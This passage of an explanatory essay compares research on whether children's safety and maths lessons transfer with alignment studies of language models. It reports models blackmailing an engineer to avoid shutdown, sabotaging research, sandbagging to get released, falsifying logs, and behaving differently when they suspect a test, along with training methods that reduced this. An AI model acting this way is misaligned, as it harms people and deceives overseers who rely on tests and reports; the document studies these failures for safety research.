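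Since the untrained group also improved, the practice on the spot may explain most of the improvement, and the earlier rehearsal may have added little. That supports the idea that safe behaviour requires practice with feedback in the real setting, though success in the place of training is not generalisation by Stokes and Baer's definition. The test with another child comes closer to generalisation because the social pressure was new, but by then the team had no untrained children left for comparison.

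In-situ training may also teach something the trainer didn't intend. A child who touches a gun and sees an adult appear at once may learn to leave guns alone, or may learn that a gun in an odd place means an adult is hiding nearby. Either lesson would produce a good score on the next secret test, but only the first would protect the child at a friend's house. A later test in a different building, with different adults, would help show which lesson the child learned.

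All of this evidence comes from a small number of children. According to Schwebel, Long and colleagues (2021), in *Study protocol*, the largest study in the series by Miltenberger and his collaborators had 45 children, and many had fewer than ten. They also cite two systematic reviews, of 12 and 10 studies of children, which found most gun-safety programmes ineffective. Programmes often improved children's knowledge without changing their behaviour. In Rutgers' *Findings suggest that children do not retain safety skills*, one reviewer says courses with active practice did slightly better than those that handed out literature, but most still failed when children had to act. Recent training studies are no larger. Miller, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Firearm injury and young children*, list one with five four-year-olds and another in which 18 parents learned online how to train their own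 child.

### Why a one-minute video did better

The most favourable result comes from a randomised trial by Sophie Kjærvik and Brad Bushman at Ohio State University, published in *JAMA Pediatrics* in 2023. According to *Study finds how to reduce risk of kids playing with a found gun* (Grabmeier, 2023), 226 children aged 8 to 12 took part, each paired with a child they already knew. Each child watched a one-minute video at home. Half the pairs saw the university's police chief, in full uniform, talk about gun safety, and the other half saw her talk about car safety.

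A week later the pairs came to a laboratory furnished as a playroom. The researchers told them the study was about children's entertainment. They watched part of a violent film and then had 20 minutes to play. A filing cabinet in the room held two real but disabled handguns, each with a sensor that counted trigger pulls. Parents and researchers watched through a hidden camera.

Of the 226 children, 216 found the guns. The Conversation's *A 1-minute gun safety video helped preteen children be more careful* reports that 39.3% of those who saw the gun video touched a gun, compared with 67.3% of those who saw the car video. The gun-video group was also less likely to pull the trigger (8.9% against 29.8%) and more likely to tell an adult (33.9% against 10.6%). Children in a pair influence each other, so the trial provides less information than testing 216 children separately would. But even if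 both children in every pair had always done the same thing, the differences in touching a gun and telling an adult would each be about three times their standard error, too large to attribute to chance.

Bushman suggests that the video worked because children respect a uniformed police chief more than the cartoon eagle in the National Rifle Association's programme. The trial can't test this explanation because both groups saw the same chief in the same uniform. It measures only the effect of what she said about guns.

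Other differences between the studies could explain their different results just as well. The Ohio children were about twice as old as those in the 2004 trial. Their lesson was also very close to the test. JournalFeed's *Does a Gun Safety Video Make Kids Safer Around Actual Guns?* prints the script, in which the chief tells children who find a real gun to leave it where it is, find an adult and say where the gun is. A week later, the children in the study found a real gun. The place, the people with them and the purpose had changed, but they didn't have to work out how a general principle applied.

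The 2004 trial was also small, with about ten children in each group, so it could have missed a real benefit. If two groups of that size truly differed as much as the Ohio groups did in touching the gun, a trial would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time.

The results also conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers judged success differently. In the training studies, the goal was for children to complete a series of steps ending with telling an adult. By that standard, the video failed for at least two-thirds of the children who saw it, because they told nobody. It usefully made dangerous behaviour less common, but a parent couldn't rely on it. When the researchers informally asked parents, most expected their own child to leave the gun alone and report it.

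Kjærvik and Bushman's test covers one week, one laboratory and families from Ohio. The children also knew they were in a study of some kind. A child who finds a gun in a university playroom may reasonably suppose an adult put it there, but has less reason to think so about a gun in a friend's bedroom.

### Arithmetic at the market stall and at a desk

In *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics*, Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tested skills that children already had. They surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi, most of whom also went to school, and secretly tested 973 of them by sending researchers who posed as ordinary customers. A buyer might ask for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, then hand over a 200-rupee note. The child had to work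 out 16 and 21 rupees, add them to get 37, and give 163 in change. The buyers chose unusual quantities so that memorised prices wouldn't help.

In Kolkata, 95% to 98% of the children gave the right total by their second try, mostly without writing anything down. Afterwards the researchers revealed who they were and gave the children school sums. Only 32% could divide a three-digit number by a single digit. The Delhi part of the study also included 471 schoolchildren with no experience of selling. They served customers in a pretend market and did the same school sums.

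| Task in Delhi | Children who worked in markets | Schoolchildren who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Three sales, real for the workers and pretend for the schoolchildren, who had paper and no time limit | 96%, 99% and 97% correct | 63%, 51% and 69% correct |
| Imaginary sales described by a researcher, paper allowed | 76% | 96% |
| Written division | 15% | 56% |
| A later round of sales, where the schoolchildren had a time limit and no paper | 85% | 10% |
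| Spoken subtraction and division, paper allowed | 45% | 59% |
| Spoken word problem about shopping, no paper, first try | 36% | 1% |

In the word problem, peas cost 100 rupees a kilogram and tomatoes cost 90. A boy with 200 rupees buys 450 grams of peas and 200 grams of tomatoes, and the children had to work out how much money he has left. The working children did far better than the schoolchildren, although both groups knew it was a test and schoolchildren often solve word problems in class.

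The paper's title overstates the failure in one direction. With paper and plenty of time, schoolchildren solved 96% of the imaginary sales, more than the working children did. Their schooling carried over to market sums, but their methods were too slow and too dependent on paper to be much use at a stall. Many turned multiplication into long addition or counted with tally marks. In MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work*, Banerjee says that they "learned an algorithm but didn't understand it". Even with paper, the same pupils did much worse in the pretend market than on the imaginary sales. Banerjee and colleagues can't rule out that the game distracted the pupils.

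The working children made more mistakes as the problems became less like sales at their own stall. When a researcher described a sale of their usual goods at the usual price, 96% of the Delhi children answered correctly. That fell to 88% with a new price, 69% with a second item added, and 61% with two items sold in an unfamiliar way, such as by the piece instead of by weight. Some of this decline occurred because the later problems had more steps and so were harder. The children also used pen and paper more often as the problems became more like schoolwork.

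Banerjee and colleagues tested several other explanations for the low scores on school sums. Paying children for right answers made no difference. Putting them at ease slightly lowered the stress they reported but did not improve their subtraction. Hints to imagine a market or to round the numbers didn't help either. However, the marking in Delhi was more lenient for the market sales, where the team accepted certain rounded answers because traders round their prices. For an exact cost of 35.5 rupees, the team also counted 30, 35, 36 and 40 as right.

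This study measured skills the children already had and did not test a course. Nobody randomly assigned children to work in a market, and the schoolchildren were on average a full grade ahead. Among the market workers, those still in school did almost twice as well on abstract problems as those who had left, but no better on the shopping problem. That suggests school added little to their market skill, though children who stay in school may differ in other ways from those who leave.

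Secrecy mattered little for the Delhi children, who scored 96% both on an announced problem about their own goods and on the first secret purchase. Being watched doesn't enable a child to divide, but a child who wants to pick up a gun can easily leave it alone while an adult is in the room. Unannounced tests are therefore most useful for conduct, which is mostly what safety tests of language models measure, because a learner may be able to do the right thing and still choose not to.

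### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises, or suspects, that someone is testing it. The suspicion can change the result, because a model that behaves well mainly when it detects a test will look safer than it is. A simple formula shows how large the error can be:

measured misalignment rate = a × m₁ + (1 − a) × m₂

Here a is the share of runs in which the model recognises the test, m₁ is its misalignment rate in those runs, and m₂ is its rate in the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test and misbehaves 30% of the time when it does not. If it recognises 10% of tests, its measured rate is 27%. If further training leads it to recognise 80% of them, the measured rate falls to 6%, even though the model still misbehaves in 30% of the runs where it does not recognise the test.

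Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research ran into this problem in a 2025 study of training models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's o3 model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in some tests it wrote that the situation looked like a test of alignment. The team found that these remarks affected how often the model misbehaved.

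Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, later traced where in training the remarks came from. They examined a stretch of o3's training that was meant only to make it more capable, came before any safety training, and included no alignment tests. Over that stretch, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model remarked on being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, so the model wasn't making the remark on every kind of test.

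They use "metagaming" for a wider habit, in which a model reasons about how someone will score or monitor its work when nothing in the scenario mentions this. For example, a model that has been told not to use code may consider whether anyone can see that it did. The model might then follow the rule when it expects a check and break it when it believes there is none. It can do this without deciding whether it is in a test or in real use, so making tests harder to identify would not be enough to solve the problem.

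In one test of o3, misbehaviour and metagaming both fell after alignment training. If awareness of testing explained all the improvement, metagaming should have risen. In the test, the model recorded measurements that broke a limit and was under pressure to falsify the log. Before alignment training, it misbehaved in 95.2% of runs and its reasoning showed metagaming in 54.9%, so it often thought about oversight and misbehaved anyway. In the released model, the rates were 0.7% for misbehaviour and 2.7% for metagaming.

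That fall has at least two possible explanations. The model may have learned to keep honest records for good reasons, or it may have learned to leave thoughts about monitoring out of its written reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on ways to tell these explanations apart. If the model has learned to leave those thoughts out, a researcher can't correct the result by counting only the runs in which it didn't mention a test.

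Results on another test moved the opposite way. The model learned that a high score would stop its developers from releasing it, which gave it a reason to answer badly on purpose. Between the end of capability training and release, the misalignment rate rose from 1.7% to 10.8%, and metagaming from 23.5% to 54.5%. A model can recognise a test and still behave badly in it, perhaps because it misjudges what the tester wants. A developer therefore can't assume that recognising a test always makes a model look better behaved, or correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount. The same doubt applies to staged scenarios such as the blackmail mailbox.

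### Tests built from real conversations

A developer can build a test from real users' conversations instead of staging one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The team takes past ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information, and cuts each one off after a user message. An unreleased model then writes the next reply, and another model checks it for misbehaviour. After the new model's release, the team repeats the measurement on its real conversations and compares the two rates of misbehaviour.

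The study analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The team had GPT-5.2 classify complete examples of the replayed conversations to see whether they looked like tests. The team also searched the tested model's reasoning for signs that it was aware of being tested.

| Source of the conversation | GPT-5.2 classifies it as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions a test of alignment | Reasoning shows metagaming |
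|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversation, replayed | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Staged tests of scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Staged tests of reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

The model could identify almost every staged test when asked, but it seldom mentioned in its reasoning that it was in one, especially in the tests of reward hacking. The large gap between the columns is a reason not to treat the ability to recognise a test as proof that the model acts on that recognition. The replayed conversations still have a clear advantage, since on all three measures they resemble real use far more than the staged tests do.

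Williams and colleagues also checked whether replay predicts what happens after release. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the results from real use. For the forbidden-content categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. Prompts that had caused trouble for previous models, which earlier practice relied on, did so in 7 of 13.

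Replay did less well against a simpler forecast, which assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model. Replay was closer to the true rate in 11 of the 20 categories, hardly better than chance. Many rates had barely changed, so the previous model's rate was already a good forecast for those categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate had changed substantially, replay was closer in 8. This result is more useful because developers most need a forecast when behaviour changes, but it comes from only 11 categories.

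The largest error concerned what the team calls calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live system, and say they have since fixed the main difference. But an automated search of replayed conversations would have revealed this behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it.

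Replay is weakest where a mistake could do the most damage. Only the last reply is new, so the method doesn't show how a conversation would develop from there. A model that edits files or sends requests also needs responses to its actions, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. OpenAI has another model simulate the responses, with access to the original session and a copy of the code. It tried this on about 120,000 sessions of its employees using Codex, its coding agent. When GPT-5.4 had to pick the real session from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But GPT-5.4 had also produced the simulated responses, and a model may miss flaws that it tends to make itself.

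Rare disasters present a different problem. If a failure occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A test of one million conversations has about a 10% chance of catching a failure that occurs once in ten million. Ordinary conversations also seldom contain a strong temptation. A developer who wants to know what a model does with a shutdown notice and a compromising secret would wait a long time for a user to supply both, just as a researcher could watch a child at home for years without seeing a gun left out. Staging the situation avoids the wait, but the model may recognise that it is being tested.

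Outside researchers can't see OpenAI's private records, so *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) repeated the method with WildChat, a public collection of 2023 and 2024 conversations that users had agreed to share. Its estimates of how often three recent models misbehaved in real use were wrong by a factor of about three on average. For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to tools and long tasks, such as lying about tool use, errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

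They also ranked 11 models from several companies by their rate of misbehaviour on WildChat. This ranking agreed with the one from Petri, Anthropic's system for staging high-risk scenarios, on 53 of 55 pairs of models. Jagadeesh's team found weak correlations between single tests, but each ranking here averages many kinds of failure, and averages tend to agree better than single tests, as they did for children's honesty. Sheahan and Carroll warn that both scores may mostly reflect common faults such as invented facts. If so, the agreement isn't evidence that ordinary chats show how a model would behave in a crisis.

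A test built from real conversations doesn't always measure ordinary use. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, Korbak, Raymond and colleagues (2026) used an OpenAI test made only of ChatGPT conversations that reliably lead models to deceive. The test can compare two models in realistic settings, but a model's score isn't the rate at which users would encounter deception. The researchers also note that their experiments didn't control for models' awareness of being tested.

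### What a secret test leaves open, and what it costs

When a child who can recite the rule picks up the gun, the lesson has failed in that situation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. A child may leave the gun alone because of the lesson, a lack of interest in guns, or unease about the room. A randomly assigned comparison group shows how much the lesson changed behaviour on average, but not why any one child behaved well. Running a model through the same scene a thousand times still gives evidence about only one kind of situation.

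Deceiving children needs a stronger justification than convenience. In the Ohio trial, parents gave permission and watched, and the guns could not fire. BiotechHunter's *Follow-up Gun Study*, a copy of the trial's public registration, states that the researchers would explain the real purpose to children and parents afterwards. The case for the trial is that announced tests had made some ineffective courses look good and parents had misjudged what their children would do, so a school relying on such tests or on parents' judgment could leave children in danger. One objection is that children can't agree to a test that works only if they don't know about it. A child may also feel tricked or ashamed, or conclude that guns in drawers are harmless because this one was.

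The secret purchases in India carried less risk for the child, since selling onions was the child's ordinary work. But the researchers asked for consent only after the first purchase. In one wave, 489 children completed a sale, and 372 of them then agreed to take part and finished the survey. The other 117 had already been tested, but did not agree to take part or did not finish the survey. Child labour is illegal in India, so a stranger's questions could be more alarming than the purchase. Ethics boards at two institutions approved the research.

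Researchers also have to decide what they owe to children who fail. In the Ohio trial, two-thirds of the children in the comparison group who found the guns touched one. Miltenberger and colleagues trained every child who failed, including those in the untrained group. This is fairer to the children, but it leaves no untrained group for a later comparison, so the researchers cannot measure how long the benefit of the training lasts.

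## Experiments that change how the lesson is taught

A hidden camera can show that a lesson failed, but not how to improve it. To find out, researchers teach the same behaviour to each group in a different way and then give every group the same test, as Miltenberger and colleagues did with gun safety. Several recent experiments of this kind bear on whether learners do better when they learn the reason for good behaviour as well as the behaviour itself.

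### A lesson on how emotions arise

An experiment in the *American Educational Research Journal* tested whether people who learn a general principle about emotions will use it unprompted when they judge how someone has reacted. The principle, called appraisal, is that before people feel an emotion, their minds judge whether an event helps or harms what they want. This happens too quickly to control, so a football fan who hears that the team has lost feels disappointed without deciding to.

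The 303 participants were American high-school graduates, nearly all aged 18 to 25, who did paid tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to study diagrams of the principle, answer 32 practice questions about everyday events and take a short quiz with feedback. Others first spent up to ten minutes looking at comic-strip scenes, in which a character reacted well to one event and badly to another, and trying to work out for themselves how emotions arise. They then had the same lesson, but with only 20 practice questions to make up the time. A comparison group read a short story by Louise Erdrich, because earlier research had suggested that literary fiction briefly improves people's understanding of other minds. The researchers describe the lesson as lasting an hour, but the whole session, including the test, took 22.5 minutes on average.

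Everyone then used an 11-point scale to rate how blameworthy various emotional reactions were. One scenario might describe an instructor who gets impatient with a student for asking many questions. A cover story made the ratings look unrelated to the lesson, and nobody suggested that participants use what they had just learned.

| Group | People | Average blame for other people's reactions | Average blame for their own imagined reactions |
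|---|---|---|---|
| Read a short story | 116 | 6.32 | 5.28 |
| Learned the principle | 100 | 5.48 | 4.49 |
| Did the preparatory exercise, then learned the principle | 87 | 5.69 | 5.15 |

The lesson alone reduced blame of others by 0.42 standard deviations and blame of oneself by 0.39. Ratings of scenarios without emotional reactions didn't change, so the taught groups had not become more lenient about everything. People used the principle without a hint, which few of Gick and Holyoak's students managed with the fortress story. But the connection was easier to notice here, because a scenario about an impatient instructor is obviously about emotion, while a tumour has no obvious link to a fortress.

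Adding the preparatory exercise did not improve the lesson. The lesson with the exercise reduced blame of others by 0.31 standard deviations, statistically no different from the lesson alone, and had almost no effect on self-blame. Similar exercises have helped in other subjects, where pupils learn more from an explanation if they first work through contrasting cases. The researchers suggest that young adults already have their own theories of emotion, and that the exercise may have reinforced those theories and made the new one harder to accept. The people who did the exercise also had 12 fewer practice questions, so the experiment can't show whether the exercise was harmful or the extra practice helped the other group.

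Ratings of blame don't show how people will behave. Someone can learn that anger starts automatically, judge an impatient instructor more kindly, and still shout at a slow cashier. Lower self-blame could help people calm down after an outburst, or make them less inclined to apologise. Low blame may not indicate empathy either, because participants who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire blamed others slightly more. The lesson also nearly gave participants the answer, since anyone who accepts that first reactions are beyond control has a reason to blame people less for them. The researchers classify the result as near transfer because the lesson and test both used short written scenarios about emotion and were only minutes apart.

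The experimenters also excluded 13 people in the taught groups who did badly on the quiz, but the comparison group took no such quiz. The results therefore apply to people who had understood the lesson. Because no group practised a skill without learning the principle, the experiment can't show whether the practice or the principle matters more.

### Teaching a belief or teaching a skill

In 2013 the psychologists David Yeager, Kali Trzesniewski and Carol Dweck published a trial that compared two courses, with 230 American pupils aged 14 to 16. Some pupils had six sessions on the idea that people can change, so someone who bullies others today may not always be a bully. Others took a course in coping skills, and a third group had no course. A month later, each pupil played an online ball game in which the other players left them out. The pupil then chose how much hot sauce one of those players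 would have to eat, knowing the player disliked spicy food.

Pupils who had learned that people can change retaliated less than those in either of the other groups, and had fewer conduct problems three months after the course. The retaliation result is stronger evidence than ratings of blame, because the pupils believed they were deciding what would happen to a real person. The game was also unlike anything in a lesson on personality.

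This trial doesn't show that principles work better than skills in general. Whether people can change bears directly on whether they deserve punishment, while a coping course mainly helps pupils feel better after someone has hurt them. Both courses weakened the link between being bullied and symptoms of depression, so each may have helped most with the problem it addressed. Yeager later argued that courses in specific skills usually fail with adolescents, but this trial tested only one such course. A fuller test would give some pupils the principle, some the practice, some both and some neither. Researchers have run experiments close to this design on language models, which are much easier to assign to four groups.

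### How Claude 4 failed, and the obvious remedy

Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4, the most capable Claude 4 model, resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs of the mailbox scenario. In one published example, a model instructed to serve American interests reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from doing so. It described using the engineer's affair as an ethical grey area and decided to go ahead. More of the usual safety training helped little when the team tested a scaled-down version on a smaller model, where the misalignment rate fell slightly and then levelled off early.

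In another test, Claude Sonnet 4 had the opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It did so more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits the hypothesis that a model falls back on behavior it learned to associate with AIs from general text. The rate was still high when the AI was called Claude.

Kutasov and colleagues first tried training on situations like the ones in the tests. They had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way of reaching it, such as sabotaging a rival system that might replace it. They collected responses to these honeypots and used another model to remove every transcript in which the AI chose the unethical option. Training Sonnet 4 on the roughly 10,000 remaining transcripts cut its misalignment rate only from 22% to 15%.

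The team then kept the same kind of scenario and changed how the AI responded. While the model wrote its responses, it had extra instructions to think about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, avoid deception and leave final decisions to humans. The team deleted these instructions before training Sonnet 4 on the responses, which contained more explicit reasoning about ethics. The rate fell to about 3%.

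| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misalignment rate, averaged over three honeypot tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct in honeypots, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct in honeypots with more ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same with more examples, 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, 3 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice, without the step that improved the users' questions | 2% |
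| Advice, without the step that improved the answers | 19% |

The results were similar when the team repeated some of these comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in each set, so the number of examples doesn't explain the drop from 15% to 3%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. That is plausible, but the extra instructions could have changed more than the reasoning. They also asked for openness and deference to humans, which may have made the AI act more cautiously in the transcripts. The published sample written without those instructions also gives a reason for refusing, that sabotage would compromise the AI's integrity, so the experiment compared more reasoning with less. To isolate the effect of reasoning, the team would have to train one model on a set of responses and a second on the same responses with the explanations cut out.

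### Learning from giving advice

In the advice transcripts, a user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting round some form of oversight. In one published example, a security engineer for a power grid complains that staff must approve any automatic defence that would affect more than 10% of the network, and asks how far to raise the limit. The rule was introduced after an automated response cut off 47,000 customers. The AI declines to choose a number, explains why the people responsible should decide, and suggests letting the system take small, reversible steps immediately while people approve the larger ones.

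Training on 3 million tokens of such advice worked as well on the honeypot tests as training on 85 million tokens of honeypot examples. The advice-trained model also showed the least misbehaviour overall in an earlier version of Anthropic's automated audit, which uses a model to test for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training directly on honeypots had not improved results on this audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on synthetic honeypots, shows the same weakness. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

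This result fits poorly with the simplest reading of the identical elements theory, because the examples that looked least like the test helped most per token. The advice was very different from the mailbox scenario in setting, format and the AI's role, but its moral content was similar. To produce the advice, the team described its worry, an AI that would take extreme action to advance its own interests, and had Claude pick out the relevant principles in its constitution. The users' problems were then based on those principles.

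Training Sonnet 4 on what to tell other people changed what the model did itself. This might also surprise Stokes and Baer, who treated saying a rule and following it as separate behaviours. One difference from the gun-safety courses is that the advice was long and specific to each problem, while the children were taught a slogan.

The quality of the answers mattered a lot. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude reread each answer alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote it to fit better. Without this step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training, so transcripts of ordinary, well-meant advice were not enough. Rewriting could have improved the reasons, the recommendations or both, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons either. Leaving out an earlier step that made the users' questions more natural raised the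 rate only to 2%, within the margin of error.

### Varying the surroundings of a request

Kutasov and colleagues also tested variety more directly, in reinforcement learning. The original training situations covered many topics, but most were harmful requests in a chat, with a short system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) or none. The team kept the users' requests, wrote longer and more varied system prompts, and added descriptions of tools the model could call, none of which were useful for the request. Models trained on a mixture that included these situations still improved faster on the honeypot tests.

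This resembles Stokes and Baer's loose teaching and may help a model learn to be careful outside plain chats too. Kutasov and colleagues call the improvement substantial in their introduction but "small but significant" in their results, and the second description is safer. They changed the tools and system prompts together, so either change could have produced the gain.

### Teaching a character through documents

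The advice transcripts appeared to work by teaching ethical reasoning, so the team next tried to teach the whole constitution. They took models that had completed only pretraining and trained them on synthetic documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and then on general conversations. With a large set of documents that emphasised stories about well-behaved AIs, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. These figures come from a single scenario and from models with little other safety training, so the 19% isn't evidence that documents work less well than advice.

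Many of the stories described an AI in an ordinary difficult conversation and narrated its thoughts as it set boundaries, handled self-criticism or stayed calm. None were about blackmail, yet adding about 12,000 of them to the other documents cut misbehaviour on the blackmail and other honeypot tests by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The skills in the stories could come from an SEL syllabus, but Kutasov and colleagues aren't sure the choice of skills matters, because any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked just as well.

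The team also turned the documents into conversations in which a user asks about the AI's values and the AI answers with the same information. Models trained on the original documents recalled the constitution better than models trained on the conversations, and made up fewer facts about it. The models that recalled it best also tended to blackmail less, which suggests that they had learned more than its wording. But their answers still differed depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think. The released model Claude Opus 4.5 has the same gap.

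Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored zero for blackmail on this evaluation. Opus 4.5 and later models were not trained on similar scenarios, so their scores are better evidence of transfer than Haiku 4.5's. But Anthropic changed many parts of its training over the same period, so the scores can't show how much each change contributed.

### Which value a model learns from its taste in cheese

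Examples of good behaviour often fit more than one rule. If a teacher praises a boy for handing in a lost purse, the boy may learn to be honest or to do what gets praised. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether training a model on documents can settle this ambiguity. A model spec is a developer's description of how its model should behave, and midtraining is another name for document training. This is a different team from the one that measured how far harmful training spreads.

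In the simplest experiment, the assistant in the conversations preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Someone might prefer cream cheese because it is cheap, because it is American, or because of the taste. The team trained one copy of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on documents saying the assistant had these preferences because it valued affordability, and another on documents saying it had them because it liked American things. The team then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards the first tended to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

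Li and colleagues then used the method against blackmail and similar misconduct. Their spec explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The conversations that followed were single exchanges without tools, whereas the test put the model in charge of a company's email.

| Model | Misalignment rate with neither | After conversations with written reasoning | After documents and conversations |
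|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Documents alone also did much worse than the combination. This agrees with the earlier finding that people often gain little from an abstract principle until they also have examples of it. For Qwen3, though, documents may mainly have reduced the number of examples it needed. As the number of conversations rose towards 80,000, the model trained on conversations with written reasoning caught up, and both approaches brought the rate close to zero. With documents, the model needed about a tenth as many conversations to reach the same level.

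In a more controlled comparison between rules and reasons, the same team wrote three specs around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third, as long as the second, broke them down into many detailed sub-rules. The team used the same amount of training for each. Both longer specs reduced misbehaviour more than the bare rules did. Explanations had a clearer advantage in preventing the model from twisting a safety rule to justify harm. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases with bare rules, 12% with sub-rules and 2% with explanations. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit of explaining a rule by spelling it out more fully.

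In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models how to apply principles instead of which principles to hold. Their models draft an answer, criticise it against a list of principles supplied with the request, and revise it if necessary. The list kept changing during training, so memorising one set would not have helped. The test used 16 principles kept out of training. A judge model preferred the trained models' answers in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons with models that only had the principles in their instructions. This is mostly near transfer, because the new principles came from the same collections as the old ones. The comparisons also don't show how often either kind of model would do harm.

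### How easily the lesson comes undone

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the cheese experiment on six models. They pointed out that documents praising affordability could make a model favour cheap things even without any cheese conversations. To show that the documents changed what the model learned from the conversations, the two together must do more than their separate effects would predict:

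joint effect = (both − conversations only) − (documents only − neither)

As an invented example, suppose a model prefers the affordable option 40% of the time with neither documents nor conversations, 50% with documents only, 45% with conversations only and 70% with both. Documents add 10 percentage points without conversations and 25 with them, so the joint effect is the difference, 15 points. Baines and colleagues calculated this effect for both values in each model. Of the 12 results, six were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could have been zero. Llama showed a joint effect for American values but none for affordability. The replication was approximate because some of the original materials weren't available, and it used one training run per condition, whereas Li and colleagues had used four.

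They did reproduce the large reduction in agentic misconduct, but it was fragile. When they reversed 2% of the conversations so that the assistant went against the spec, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31%. That was still much lower than the 65% for a model trained on the same conversations without the documents. With 20% reversed, the rate was back at its original 67%.

A second experiment used an invented world, so that pretraining could not supply the answers. An AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter that shares out the work or by choosing the cheapest crew. The team trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, first on 190 million tokens about clerks who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both policies led to the same choice. When the policies later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the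 time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour the cheapest crew cut this to 13%. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would have missed the change.

Rules that appeared in the documents but not in the examples carried over weakly, even when every example followed the charter. GLM-4.5-Air followed two such rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the documents. The gain was smaller when the documents described the rules without showing a clerk applying them.

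### Why OpenAI found almost no effect

In March 2026 OpenAI reported a test of document training on a model about the size of its o4-mini. The team used fictional articles, papers, lectures and stories in which an AI faces a dilemma and chooses the safe action. Tice and colleagues had made these documents for their pretraining study. One version of the model was trained on about 340 million tokens of them, another on the same amount about AIs that choose the harmful action, and a third on neither. All three then had the same training in mathematics, coding and other reasoning tasks.

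On Tice and colleagues' two-choice questions, the model trained on documents about good AIs did best and the one trained on documents about bad AIs did worst. The gap was smaller on questions the documents had not covered, and in both cases it was smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. In more realistic chats the pattern mostly disappeared. Models trained on either set of documents behaved at least as well as the model trained on neither, and on one test of concern for human well-being, the documents about bad AIs helped more than those about good AIs. In agentic tests of scheming and of cheating on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

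| | Kutasov and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Documents about Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs that live up to it | Accounts of various fictional AIs choosing the safe action in a dilemma |
| Amount | Over 300 million tokens in a large set | About 340 million tokens |
| Later training | General conversations (safety-focused ones in some versions), followed in one experiment by reinforcement learning to avoid harm | Supervised and reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, with no safety training |
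| Model | The pretrained models behind Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 | A model about the size of o4-mini |
| Tests | Blackmail, two other honeypots, questions about the constitution and an automated audit | Two-choice questions, seven chat tests including blackmail, and agentic tests of scheming and cheating |

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because both teams tested a version of the blackmail scenario and both saw gains from documents on it. OpenAI's model did best after stories about good AIs, second best after stories about bad ones, and worst with no such documents. OpenAI counts this test among its chat evaluations, so the result doesn't affect its agentic average. Anthropic's largest reported gain from documents is on the same scenario. If documents help with blackmail more than with cheating on code, some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Kutasov and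 colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from cheating when its training rewards cheating.

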